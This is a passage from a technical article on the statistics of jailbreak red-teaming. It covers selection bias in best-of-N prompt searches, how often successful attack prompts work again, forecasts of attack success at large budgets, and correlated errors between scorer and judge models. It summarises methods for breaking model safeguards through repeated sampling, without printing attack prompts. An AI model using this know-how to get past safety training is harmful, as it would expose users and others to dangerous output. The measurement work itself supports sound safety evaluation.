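A bidder's rivals have all appraised the same tract, so fifty lower figures are evidence about that tract, but in a prompt search the other 99 scores are for different prompts. Once the red-teamer knows the distribution of the pool, a low score for one prompt gives no information about another's replay rate.

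N still affects the average overstatement, because a larger pool tends to produce a higher winning score, and the formula subtracts a fixed share of the distance between that score and m. The correction therefore already grows with N, so subtracting more for the number of candidates would count the same effect twice.

*A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) demonstrates this with a simulation of drug screening. Each run generated ten true values and ten measurements whose noise had four times the variance of the true values, so the shrinkage factor should have been 0.20. Senn picked one of the ten at random in 500 runs and the one with the highest measurement in another 500. The fitted slope of true value on measurement was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher measurements, but a given measurement predicted about the same true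 value in both groups.

### Dawid's selection paradox

The statistician Philip Dawid had made the general point in 1994 that a Bayesian needs no extra adjustment for selection. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior distribution. The posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the analyst chose a prompt in advance or chose it because it scored highest.

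This conflicts with ordinary statistical practice, in which an analyst has to adjust any estimate selected for being large. The conflict is sharpest when the Bayesian uses a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, because the posterior then centres on the score itself. For a winning prompt that scored 0.55, the Bayesian would report 0.55, which a frequentist calls biased.

*Bayesian Selective Inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020) reports that Dawid himself attributed the problem to the prior. A flat prior corresponds to a very large t in the shrinkage formula, so it makes a strong assumption, even though it seems to express ignorance. It assumes that the prompts differ enormously and that noise has almost no effect on their ranking. The overstatement would be close to zero if this were true, but if the prompts are similar, the flat prior removes a correction that the red-teamer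 needs.

In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, Yekutieli (2008) simulated 100,000 true values with noisy measurements, used a standard test to select the 932 most striking ones, and calculated 95% intervals. With the correct prior, the intervals contained 95.3% of the selected true values. With a flat prior, they contained 95.1% of all 100,000 but only 65.4% of the selected ones.

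Yekutieli also argues that even a correct prior is sometimes not enough, because the right prediction can depend on how the selected case came about. Suppose that students' abilities and exam errors both follow a standard normal distribution. If only students with a positive mark go to college, a college professor who sees a mark of 1 should predict an ability of 0.5, the usual shrunken value. If instead each student's ability stays fixed while the marks vary, and a schoolteacher is allowed to make predictions only from positive marks, Yekutieli's prediction for a mark of 1 is only 0.10. It is lower because weak students also get a positive mark now and then, and the teacher ignores all their other marks.

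*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to product testing at Meta. Shrinkage with a correct prior needs no extra adjustment when a company tests many different changes and launches the ones that do well, but an adjustment is necessary when it tests one change many times and estimates the effect from only the successful tests.

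Searching over different prompts is like the first case. Testing one prompt repeatedly and reporting only the best result is like the second, where the number of tests matters again, as the number of bidders does in an auction. A red-teamer who still has all the batches can average them, but a reader who sees only the best batch needs a formula.

Rasines and Young are less comfortable with leaving selection out. They note that it isn't always clear which of the two descriptions fits, and recommend adjusting in any case. They also object that a Bayesian estimate can be right on average but badly wrong for particular true values. In the worked example, a prompt with a replay rate of 0.20 that happened to score 0.55 would get a corrected figure of 0.375, which is still far too high. Stronger prompts with the same score balance this error across the pool, but that hardly helps someone who cares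 about this one prompt. But if a red-teamer applies the extra adjustment to a pool of different prompts whose distribution is known, the result will be too low on average. For an ordinary best-of-N search, plain shrinkage seems the better default, and sending the winner again is a better way to learn about that particular prompt.

### Estimating the prior from the pool

So far we have assumed that the red-teamer knows m and t. In practice, they usually have to estimate both, and the most convenient way is to use the same N scores, which statisticians call empirical Bayes. The average score estimates m, and the variance of the scores, minus s², estimates t².

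The number of candidates now also matters because a larger pool gives better estimates. In the worked example with a hundred prompts, misestimating the variance of the scores by one standard error would move the shrinkage factor from its true value of 0.50 to about 0.42 or 0.56. With ten prompts, the same error would move it to about 0.05 or 0.66. About one time in eight, ten scores would vary less than expected from noise alone, so the estimate of t² would be negative. The usual remedy is to set the estimate to zero, which gives every prompt the same corrected rate.

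Senn considers the case where the group's average is uncertain. Related drugs may all be fairly good or all fairly bad, so the other drugs' results help to show what kind of group the winner came from. In Senn's example, the top drug has a measured effect of 3 and the rest average 1. If the group average is known in advance to be zero, the corrected value is 2. If instead all the drugs have the same true effect, Senn's formula gives about 1.27 for a group of five and 1.01 for a group of a hundred. Dawid's argument still holds, because the analyst still uses all the scores and it makes no difference that one of them was the highest.

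But readers of a red-team report often don't have all the scores. If they know only that the best prompt scored 0.55, and not how good the pool was, N matters a great deal, because a top score of 0.55 out of a thousand suggests a weaker pool than the same score out of ten. If t and s are both 0.10 and nothing is known about m, the reader should subtract the average overstatement from the score, a correction that resembles the bidder's discount. The corrected score is 0.44 for the best of ten and 0.32 for the best of a thousand.

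Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, work out an intermediate case, where the analyst has some idea of the group average but otherwise knows only the winning measurement and the number of candidates. In their example, there are ten candidates, the noise has four times the variance of the true values, and half of the true variance is shared by the whole group. For a winning measurement of 3.25, ordinary shrinkage gives an estimate of 0.65, but the correct estimate is 0.40. Their general formula also covers errors that candidates share, and these errors can reduce or reverse the difference.

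A wrong prior causes larger errors than a slightly noisy one. Suppose the red-teamer in the worked example believes that t is 0.20 when it is really 0.10. The factor becomes 0.8 and the average corrected score 0.48, about 11 points above the real replay rate. Believing that t is 0.05 produces an error of the same size in the other direction. Half of any error in m carries over to the corrected score in this example, so an m that is 10 points too high raises the score by 5 points. Red-teamers could easily make this mistake by taking m from tests of an older target that was easier to attack.

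The estimate of the noise can also be wrong. A red-teamer might estimate s by having the scorer rate the same responses several times. This measures the scorer's inconsistency but misses consistent errors, such as overrating a certain style of response. If consistent errors made up half of the noise variance, the red-teamer would mistake them for real differences between prompts, use a factor of 0.75 instead of 0.50, and report 0.47 for a winner whose average replay rate is 0.38.

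A prompt pool might also contain many useless prompts and a few that work nearly every time, and shrinkage based on a normal distribution will then pull the good ones down too far. Mudd and colleagues therefore shrink extreme results less. They estimate the overall spread from past experiments, then widen it for any experiment whose result is far from the centre. With the pool average as the centre, their formula would turn a score of 0.55 in the worked example into 0.47. This protects a real outlier, but it leaves more than half of the overstatement in place if the pool is normally distributed.

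Hu and Tang found the opposite problem. Some of their rewritten instructions were terrible, which gave the scores a heavy-tailed distribution, and the normal model then made scores look more reliable than they were. This is probably because a few terrible candidates increase the estimated spread without making the top candidates any easier to tell apart. A red-teamer whose pool includes many broken prompts could have the same problem.

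Empirical Bayes can still make a large difference in practice. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) ran eight rounds of prompt selection on a mental-health chatbot, testing up to three new system prompts on real users in each round. Multiplying the winners' measured gains together gave an estimated 29.4% increase in users returning the next day. Shrinking each gain towards the average of the tested prompts reduced the estimate to 13.2%. The company's general statistics showed an increase of 13.7% over the same period, but other parts of the app had also changed, so the close match may be partly a coincidence.

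Hu and Tang compared the corrected numbers with better measurements. When they estimated the shrinkage factor from the scores of an ongoing run with 16 test questions, the winners' average corrected lead was within 0.6 points of the real one, while the uncorrected lead was off by 5.0 points. The estimate from any single run was much less reliable. They also used a prior from a separate pilot study to predict the overstatement for the first change accepted in each of a new set of runs. With 16 questions, the predicted overstatement averaged 9.0 points and the observed one 9.1. On one task, sorting banking questions, the prediction was 7.0 but the real figure was 12.9.

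## How often a successful attack prompt works a second time

In many prompt searches, the red-teamer sends each candidate prompt to the target once, the judge returns 1 or 0, and the search stops at the first 1. The winner's selection score is then always 100%, however good the prompt is. To learn its replay rate, the red-teamer has to send the prompt again or know something about the pool it came from.

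### Stopping at the first success

Write q for the chance that a given prompt succeeds when the red-teamer sends it. Suppose that the candidates for one request are independent draws from a pool in which q varies, and that the judge makes no mistakes. A prompt with q = 0.5 is ten times as likely to succeed on its only attempt as a prompt with q = 0.05, so each prompt's chance of ending up among the successes is proportional to q. If f(q) is the density of q in the pool, the density among successful prompts is q × f(q)/E[q], and their average replay rate is

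E[q²]/E[q] = E[q] + Var(q)/E[q].

The more the success probability q varies across prompts, the further a successful prompt's replay rate exceeds the pool average. If every prompt has q = 0.02, the replay rate is also 2%. If every prompt works either always or never, the replay rate is 100%.

N doesn't appear in the formula because the failures before the first success all came from other prompts, and since the draws are independent, those failures give no information about the successful prompt. A prompt found on the search's third attempt has the same expected replay rate as one found on the three-thousandth. A larger N only makes the search more likely to find a success.

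For a pool with a Beta(α, β) distribution, the formula simplifies to (α + 1)/(α + β + 1), which is also the shrinkage estimate after one success in one attempt. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average prompt works 9% of the time, while a prompt that has succeeded once works again 1.4/5.4, or about 26%, of the time. That is nearly triple the average, but a red-teamer who reported the selection score of 100% would overstate the prompt's success rate by 74 percentage points.

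### Why the average can fall with N

Red-teamers usually average over many requests, and then N matters again. Suppose that the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution describes how requests differ, while all prompts for the same request have the same chance p. This is how Feng and colleagues used it in a simulation. After N attempts, a request with chance p has produced a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the average replay rate of the successful prompts is

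E[p × (1 − (1 − p)^N)] / E[1 − (1 − p)^N].

With one attempt per request, nearly all the successes come from easy requests, and 26% of the successful prompts work a second time, as before. With more attempts, some harder requests also succeed, but the prompts that succeed on them rarely work again.

| Attempts per request | ASR@N if only prompts differ | Replay rate | ASR@N if only requests differ | Replay rate |
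|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 26% | 9% | 26% |
| 10 | 61% | 26% | 41% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 26% | 74% | 12% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 26% | 89% | 10% |

The average rate at which a successful prompt works a second time falls as N rises because the mix of requests being averaged changes, not because any prompt gets worse. The average could also rise, for example if the hardest requests have a few rare prompts that work every time.

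Both kinds of variation are probably present in most red-team data, but collecting only one response per prompt can't separate them. ASR@N depends on the average success rate for each request, and the same average could come from a few excellent prompts or many mediocre ones. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) separated them by sending each of 100 prompts 300 times for each of 400 requests. On the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the prompts' success rates for a typical request roughly followed a Beta(0.41, 8) distribution. Under that distribution, the average prompt works 4.9% of the time, and the first-success formula gives a replay rate of 15%. Both numbers include the errors of a lenient automated judge.

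### The 2024 resampling test

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made an early direct measurement in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, checked by hand every output their judge flagged, and then resent each successful prompt 100 times. With the target model's temperature at 1, text prompts worked again about 30% of the time on average. The rate was 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45% on Claude 3 Opus, 26% on GPT-4o mini, 24% on GPT-4o, 16% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers have long since replaced all of these models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

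Hughes and colleagues seem to slightly overstate their case when they conclude that their attack exploits randomness and doesn't discover reliable patterns. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 attempts produced a success on only 41% of requests, so for most requests a typical prompt must work far less than 46% of the time. The successful prompts were better than typical, though some of this advantage may have come from easy requests.

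### Requiring ten harmful verdicts

In May 2026, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit of Qualcomm proposed making reliability part of the attack success rate. They tested Best-of-N and three other attacks. In PAIR and TAP, a language model revises the prompt in response to feedback, while Crescendo spreads the attack over several turns of a conversation. The targets were five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, three from Meta's Llama family and one each from Google and IBM. Two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, judged the responses. The requests came from the public test set JailbreakBench, and each attack ran with five random seeds.

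Their metric, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), multiplies k verdicts together:

CAS = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k,

where each r is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 otherwise. An attack therefore counts only if all k verdicts are harmful. When they raised k from one to ten, the share of attacks counted as successful fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations of attack, target and judge that they tried. PAIR dropped from 96% to 80%. The largest fall was for Best-of-N against the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the larger judge. PAIR still did better than TAP, and TAP better than Best-of-N. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that the usual single verdict overstates success by 12 to 24 points.

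The paper's own test of the judge's temperature casts doubt on this. With the judge at temperature 0, ten verdicts gave exactly the same success rate as one in every combination. At temperature 1, the success rates were 15 to 54 points lower than at temperature 0, and Crescendo's ten-verdict rate fell from 86% to 32%. If the target had written a new response for each verdict, some responses would presumably have been harmful and others not, and even a perfectly consistent judge would have returned mixed verdicts. The judge therefore appears to have read the same response ten times. If so, the fall of 12 to 24 points measures how often the judge's verdicts on the same response differ, not how often the prompt would work again.

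Some of the results also rest on very little data. The comparison of random seeds used only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict moved the success rate by 10 points, and with the larger judge the Best-of-N results varied by 50 points between seeds. An appendix calculates confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts rather than ten. If the main comparison used the same ten prompts with five seeds, a 12-point fall would be six attacks out of fifty.

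Monteuuis and colleagues also applied the rule during the search, accepting a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row. They say the target writes a new response each time at this stage. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one raised the later ten-verdict success rate by 12 to 30 points, as one would expect from a more demanding search. In a Beta(0.4, 4) pool, a prompt that has succeeded ten times out of ten has an expected replay rate of 10.4/14.4, or 72%, compared with 26% after a single success. But only about one prompt in 4,300 would pass.

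### A correction or a stricter question

Suppose a red-teamer writes a hundred prompts without selecting among them, and each works 90% of the time. Sending each prompt once gives an average success rate of 90%, which is correct. If the red-teamer instead sends each prompt ten times and counts only those that never fail, the rate is 0.9^10, or 35%. Because the prompts weren't selected, there is no winner's curse, and the 55-point fall comes entirely from the stricter definition of success.

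The same thing happens with prompts that a search has selected. In the Beta(0.4, 4) pool, a prompt chosen at its first success has a 26% chance of working on one fresh attempt, an 82% chance of working at least once in ten, and a 0.2% chance of working all ten times. All three figures are correct, and none is a corrected version of another. An appendix by Monteuuis and colleagues makes much the same point in symbols. The expected success rate under their rule is E[p^k], which, as k grows, approaches the share of prompts that never fail.

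To remove the selection bias, the red-teamer has to discard the trial that selected the prompt and test the prompt again. One fresh trial per prompt is enough for an unbiased average across prompts, and more trials make the estimate more precise. The red-teamer should average these trials, because requiring them to agree introduces a new bias. Unanimity filters out a judge's random false positives, but it also discards real successes. A judge that correctly labels a certain response harmful 95% of the time would label it harmful ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. Unanimity also doesn't filter out errors that the judge makes every time.

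The stricter question can still matter, for example to someone who publishes a prompt for others and wants one that hardly ever fails. But an attacker who can try again has little reason to care about the difference between 72% and 100%.

*JailWAM* (2026) tested how reliably attack prompts work in simulated robot control. It tried 1,000 prompts from each of several language models on up to 20 starting arrangements of the scene. Every prompt had already worked in at least one arrangement. The share that remained successful fell for every model as the number of arrangements grew. But if a prompt had to succeed in every arrangement to count, this share could only fall or stay the same, so the fall alone is weak evidence that the original successes were lucky.

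### Predicting ASR@N from a small sample

Selection doesn't inflate ASR@N if the judge is right, but measuring it at N = 1,000 takes a thousand attempts per request. Estimating it as 1 − (1 − p̂)^N, where p̂ is the success rate observed in fewer attempts, gives too low a figure on average. If a request produced one success in 100 attempts, this formula puts its chance of at least one success in 100 at 63%, even though the request did succeed within those 100 attempts. If a request produced no successes, the estimate is zero however large N is.

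For k no larger than the n attempts already made, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses an unbiased formula from earlier work on code generation. If c of the n attempts succeeded, the estimate is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Beyond n attempts, this formula no longer works, and researchers have to assume something about requests that haven't yet produced a success.

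Feng and colleagues fit their Beta distribution by choosing the α and β that make the observed success counts most likely. The number of successes for a request then follows a Beta-binomial distribution. Working with counts avoids treating a request with no successes as if its true rate were known to be zero. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) shows this problem in an older method that grouped observed rates into bins. In a test where the true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, that method put too much weight on rates near zero.

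The last step of the method extends the measured curve:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

With α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.40. If 26% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, about 10% should remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts.

To check their forecasts, Feng and colleagues ran 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests, for twelve combinations of attack, target and judge. Their forecasts of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The largest error was 6.05 points, where they predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high. The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine combinations. In the other three, the results were borderline or too many requests had success rates close to 0 or 1.

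These forecasts are good, and much better than the shortcut's, but they depend on the assumed distribution. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts per request generally can't determine the success rate beyond n attempts, even with an unlimited number of requests. Two distributions can produce exactly the same counts for n attempts but different success rates after that. If all we know is that 26% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, then under one of their bounds ASR@1000 could be anywhere from 74% to practically 100%. The full counts narrow this range, sometimes by a lot. In their tests on mathematics and programming problems, 16 attempts per problem left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty for one standard set of mathematics problems was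 only about 3%.

Feng and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget of 10,000 attempts, making about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests gave the most stable estimate of α. This split is sensible if the Beta distribution is right, but if it is wrong, extra requests will only make the wrong forecast more precise, and the red-teamer would learn more from making more attempts on fewer requests.

### The challenge to the power law

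In the Beta model, the share of unbroken requests eventually shrinks as a power of N with a fixed exponent, α. Hughes and colleagues had already fitted a similar power law to their data without deriving it from a distribution. Using 1,000 attempts per request, they predicted the text attack's success rate at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions also tended to be too low where the final rate was high.

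Biroli argued in September 2026 that there is no fixed exponent. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli instead models the success rates of requests as approximately log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A log-normal distribution contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the unbroken requests run out faster as N grows. A forecast with a fixed exponent would then overestimate how many requests stay unbroken, which fits the direction of most errors in Feng and colleagues' results.

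Biroli fitted both models to data from up to 100 prompts per request and compared their forecasts with results from up to 10,000. Feng and colleagues' forecasts of the share of unbroken requests were typically off by a factor of 1.7 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on the other, while Biroli's were off by a factor of about 1.2 on both. Biroli's model also did better with a second judge and when he fitted both models to half of the requests and tested them on the other half.

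The disagreement is smaller when measured in ASR@N. If 5% of requests are unbroken and the forecast is 9.5%, the forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.9. But the predicted ASR@N is 90.5% instead of 95%, an error well within the range that Feng and colleagues reported. Their method seems good enough for estimating how much of a test set an attacker will break at ten times the measured budget. Biroli's evidence favours the log-normal model for estimating how many requests remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts, at least for small open-weight targets. Most of these experiments used an attack that needs access to the target's internals, and nobody has yet shown that the result holds for the largest commercial models.

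*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports another departure from the power law. It finds that adding an adversarial injection to the prompt can change slow, polynomial growth in the success rate into exponential growth. Biroli suspects that the size of the test set produces such curves. Once only the hardest request remains unbroken, the chance that it stays unbroken decays exponentially, because each further attempt reduces it by the same factor. When Biroli drew random subsets of the requests, the larger subsets reached this stage later. But Biroli tested random variations of prompts, not injections, so the explanation may not apply to Halder and colleagues' attacks.

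All of these methods predict what a particular judge will count as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. ASR@100 was 100% when the judge was a search for refusal phrases and 50% when it was the language model Qwen3.

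## Selecting with one model and judging with another

If one model selects the best response and a different model judges it, the first model's errors in that response's favor should not inflate its final score. This holds only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones.

### The scorer-and-judge experiment

Huang and colleagues used one classifier as the scorer for their 392 responses per request and another as the judge. They trained both in the same way, on different examples from the same source.

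Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran the experiment on the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using the same 100 harmful requests. They sent each request unaltered 49 times at each of 49 settings that control how the model draws its words, which produced 240,100 responses per model. For each request and setting, they then compared letting the scorer choose the best of the 49 responses with letting the judge choose. Using the scorer led to "only a modest reduction" in the success rate, which they show in a graph without giving a number.

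The success rate can't be higher when the scorer chooses the response than when the judge does, because the scorer's one pick has to pass, whereas with the judge choosing, a request counts as broken if any of its 49 responses passes. The gap between the two rates is the share of requests for which the scorer picked a failing response even though a passing one existed. A scorer that picked at random would only have matched the single-response rate, about 20% on the larger model, so a modest gap means that the two classifiers respond to much the same features.

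Those features may be signs of real harm. If both classifiers are accurate, their scores contain little noise, so the winning responses are about as harmful as they look and the gap is small. But the classifiers learned from the same kind of examples, so they may also overrate the same harmless responses. The scorer would then pick a response because of an error that the judge also makes, and the gap would again be small.

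The experiment had no human labels, which could have helped show whether the scorer and the judge share errors. People would label the scorer's picks and a random sample of the other responses, and researchers would measure how often the judge had rated a response harmful when people called it harmless. This rate should be the same in both groups if the two classifiers err independently, and higher among the scorer's picks if they share errors.

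It also selected responses rather than prompts. A response is a fixed text, so the only noise in rating it comes from the classifiers. When a red-teamer resends a selected prompt, the judge reads a new response, so the scorer and the judge should share less error. The remaining shared error comes mainly from any style of response that the prompt reliably produces and both models misread.

### How much of the overstatement survives

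Suppose, as in the earlier normal model, that the scorer rates a prompt at its replay rate θ plus an error ε with standard deviation s. The judge rates it at θ plus its own error η, which also has standard deviation s. The two errors are jointly normal with correlation r, and neither depends on θ. The judge's expected error, given the scorer's, is then

E[η | ε] = r × ε.

The winner's ε averages the full overstatement. The red-teamer never looked at η when choosing, so selection affects it only through ε, and the winner's η averages

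r × k_N s²/√(t² + s²).

A share r of the overstatement therefore remains in the second model's score. With r = 0.8, that is about 14 of the 17.7 points in the worked example. The scorer gives the winner 0.55 on average and the judge gives it 0.52, but the winner's replay rate is 0.38. A red-teamer who saw only the two scores would probably think the judge had confirmed the result.

The difference between the two figures averages (1 − r) times the overstatement, or about 3.5 points here. A scorer with noise of about 4 points instead of 10, and errors unrelated to the judge's, would produce the same difference but would overstate by only 3.5 points. The experiment on Llama 2 is ambiguous because a small difference can come from either a small overstatement or a large r.

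If the judge's errors have a different standard deviation from the scorer's, the share of the overstatement that remains is r times the judge's standard deviation divided by the scorer's. With r = 0.8, 40% remains if the judge's standard deviation is half the scorer's. If it is 50% larger, 120% remains, so the judge's figure is further from the truth than the scorer's.

Adding judges doesn't solve the problem. If every judge on a panel has the same correlation r with the scorer, the average of their errors is still r × ε. The panel's verdict varies less from prompt to prompt, but its bias on the winning prompt is just as large.

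A red-teamer also can't infer r from how closely the two sets of scores agree, because accurate models agree too. The scores have correlation (t² + r s²)/(t² + s²), which is 0.9 when r = 0.8 and t = s. It is also 0.9 when the errors are independent (r = 0) and the standard deviation of the replay rates is three times that of the noise (t = 3s).

For yes-or-no verdicts, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two models both accept a false claim as

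p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their false positive rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates equal p, a judge passes a failed attack that the scorer has already wrongly passed with probability p + ρ(1 − p).

The table applies this to a request for which all 49 responses are harmless. Both models have a false positive rate of 5%, errors on different responses are independent, and the scorer picks a response it wrongly judges harmful whenever there is one.

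| Correlation ρ | Judge passes a response that the scorer wrongly passed | Request wrongly counted as broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.26 | 30% | 28% |
| 0.36 | 39% | 36% |
| 0.80 | 81% | 75% |
| 1 (the judge selects for itself) | 100% | 92% |

A separate judge is worth having, since even at ρ = 0.36 it cuts false successes from 92% to 36%. But 36% is still seven times the rate a reader would expect from a judge with a 5% false positive rate.

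### The same two classifiers checked by hand

Nguyen and colleagues used Huang's scorer and judge on 100 attempts at each of 50 unaltered requests and read some of the responses themselves. The judge passed the scorer's pick for 80% of the requests, but their informal review found a harmful response for only about 42%, close to Qwen3's 50%. If the 42% figure is right, at least 19 of the 40 requests that the two classifiers counted as broken had no harmful response. Some of the responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. The review relied on one author's subjective judgement, so the exact share is uncertain.

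The result for Vicuna is harder to explain away. Nguyen and colleagues translated each request into four less common languages, translated the responses back into English and had the scorer pick one of the four. The judge passed 40 of the 50 picks. Nguyen and colleagues then read all 50 and found that 31 translated the request back instead of answering it. At least 21 of the 40 picks that the judge passed were therefore not answers, even if all ten that it rejected were among those 31.

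This supports the shared-error explanation, though it doesn't give a value for r. With only four candidates per request, the scorer may often have had nothing better to pick, and nobody checked how often the judge passes the responses the scorer didn't pick. The judge also makes mistakes in the other direction, or at least applies a different standard of success from Qwen3. It counted no successes for DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, while Qwen3 gave the attack a 37% success rate.

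Huang and colleagues noticed that their judge passed some responses made up entirely of end-of-text or unknown-word markers, and they filtered these out. Very random settings are likely to produce more such nonsense. They also had the highest best-of-49 success rates, so a small gap between scorer and judge is least reassuring there.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

A red-teamer could choose a judge from another company to try to lower r. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied shared errors across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies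 had built them.

Shared mistakes can be even more common in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them.

These agreement rates aren't values of r. The closest measurement of r comes from another test by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This is probably too high, because a human rating can also be wrong, and its error is then counted in both models' errors. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models' ratings, a true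 correlation of 0.30 would produce a measured one of 0.65.

The same problem is worse in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when forecasting 568 yes-or-no events. Spiro concludes that the three models work almost like a single forecaster. But this measure counts the gap between a forecast probability and a yes-or-no outcome as error, even when the probability is correct. If two forecasters both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are perfectly correlated by this measure, though neither has made a mistake.

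Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had better labels. Nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each pair. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. For a panel of k judges with average correlation φ, the equivalent number of independent votes is

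k/(1 + (k − 1)φ),

which is about 2.2 for these nine. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine models were wrong, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 15 open-weight models to tell true claims from false ones. The classifiers' errors had a correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for cross-family pairs. Because the classifiers were wrong roughly a fifth of the time, many of their joint errors were coincidences, which a lower correlation can't prevent. For a judge with a false positive rate of 5%, correlation causes most of the joint errors, so changing families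 should help more.

| Study | Task | Correlation of errors | Points surviving out of 17.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, different families | True or false claims | 0.26 | 4.6 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, same family | True or false claims | 0.36 | 6.4 |
| Kohli | Logical relations | 0.39 | 6.9 |
| Kim and colleagues | Rating résumés | 0.65 | 11.5 |
| Spiro | Forecasting | 0.77 | 13.7 |

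The last column is a rough guide, because it assumes equally noisy models and none of the tasks involved grading jailbreaks. The first three correlations are for right-or-wrong answers. They would probably be higher for the underlying scores, because reducing a score to pass or fail discards information. For models from different companies, an r between 0.3 and 0.6 seems more plausible than 0.8.

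A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for two classifiers trained alike. Training them on separate examples may do little to prevent shared errors if the examples come from the same source. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the two classifiers in each pair on separate halves of the data, the correlation fell by only 0.04 with one method and did not fall at all with the other.

Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities grow. When nine models graded other models' answers without an answer key, they favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice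 version of the test (51% to 41%).

### Trying the selected prompts on other models

Red-teamers can also select prompts that work on a few development models, using success there to predict what will work elsewhere. They then test the winners on models that played no part in the selection, so lucky responses from the development models can't inflate the result.

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) selected prompts using four small open-weight models and tested them on ten others. They ran existing attacks on 200 harmful requests to build a pool of prompts, ranked each prompt by how many of the four models it had broken, and kept the top 500. On the ten other models, these prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts chosen at random from the same pool, so the benefit of selection evidently carried over to models that weren't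 used to select.

Some of the 29-point gain comes from the choice of requests. The top 500 prompts covered only 77.5% of the 200 requests, presumably because prompts for easier requests ranked higher. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the best prompts for each request in turn, covering all 200, the success rate was 73.3%, still 20 points above random selection.

In a wider test, 10 of 13 held-out models had a higher success rate than the average development model. This does not rule out a winner's curse. The development models included Llama 2 7B, which refuses unusually often, so the held-out models may have been easier targets, and that could hide an overstated success rate on the development models. Success rates for individual models ranged from 7% on a variant of Llama 3 8B to 97% on one version of Gemma 3.

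Zhang and colleagues checked whether the prompts were tailored to particular model families. When they removed both Llama models from the development set and selected again, the success rate on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 only fell from 93.8% to 93.6%. Removing Gemma lowered the rates on two other Gemma models by at most 1.6 percentage points.

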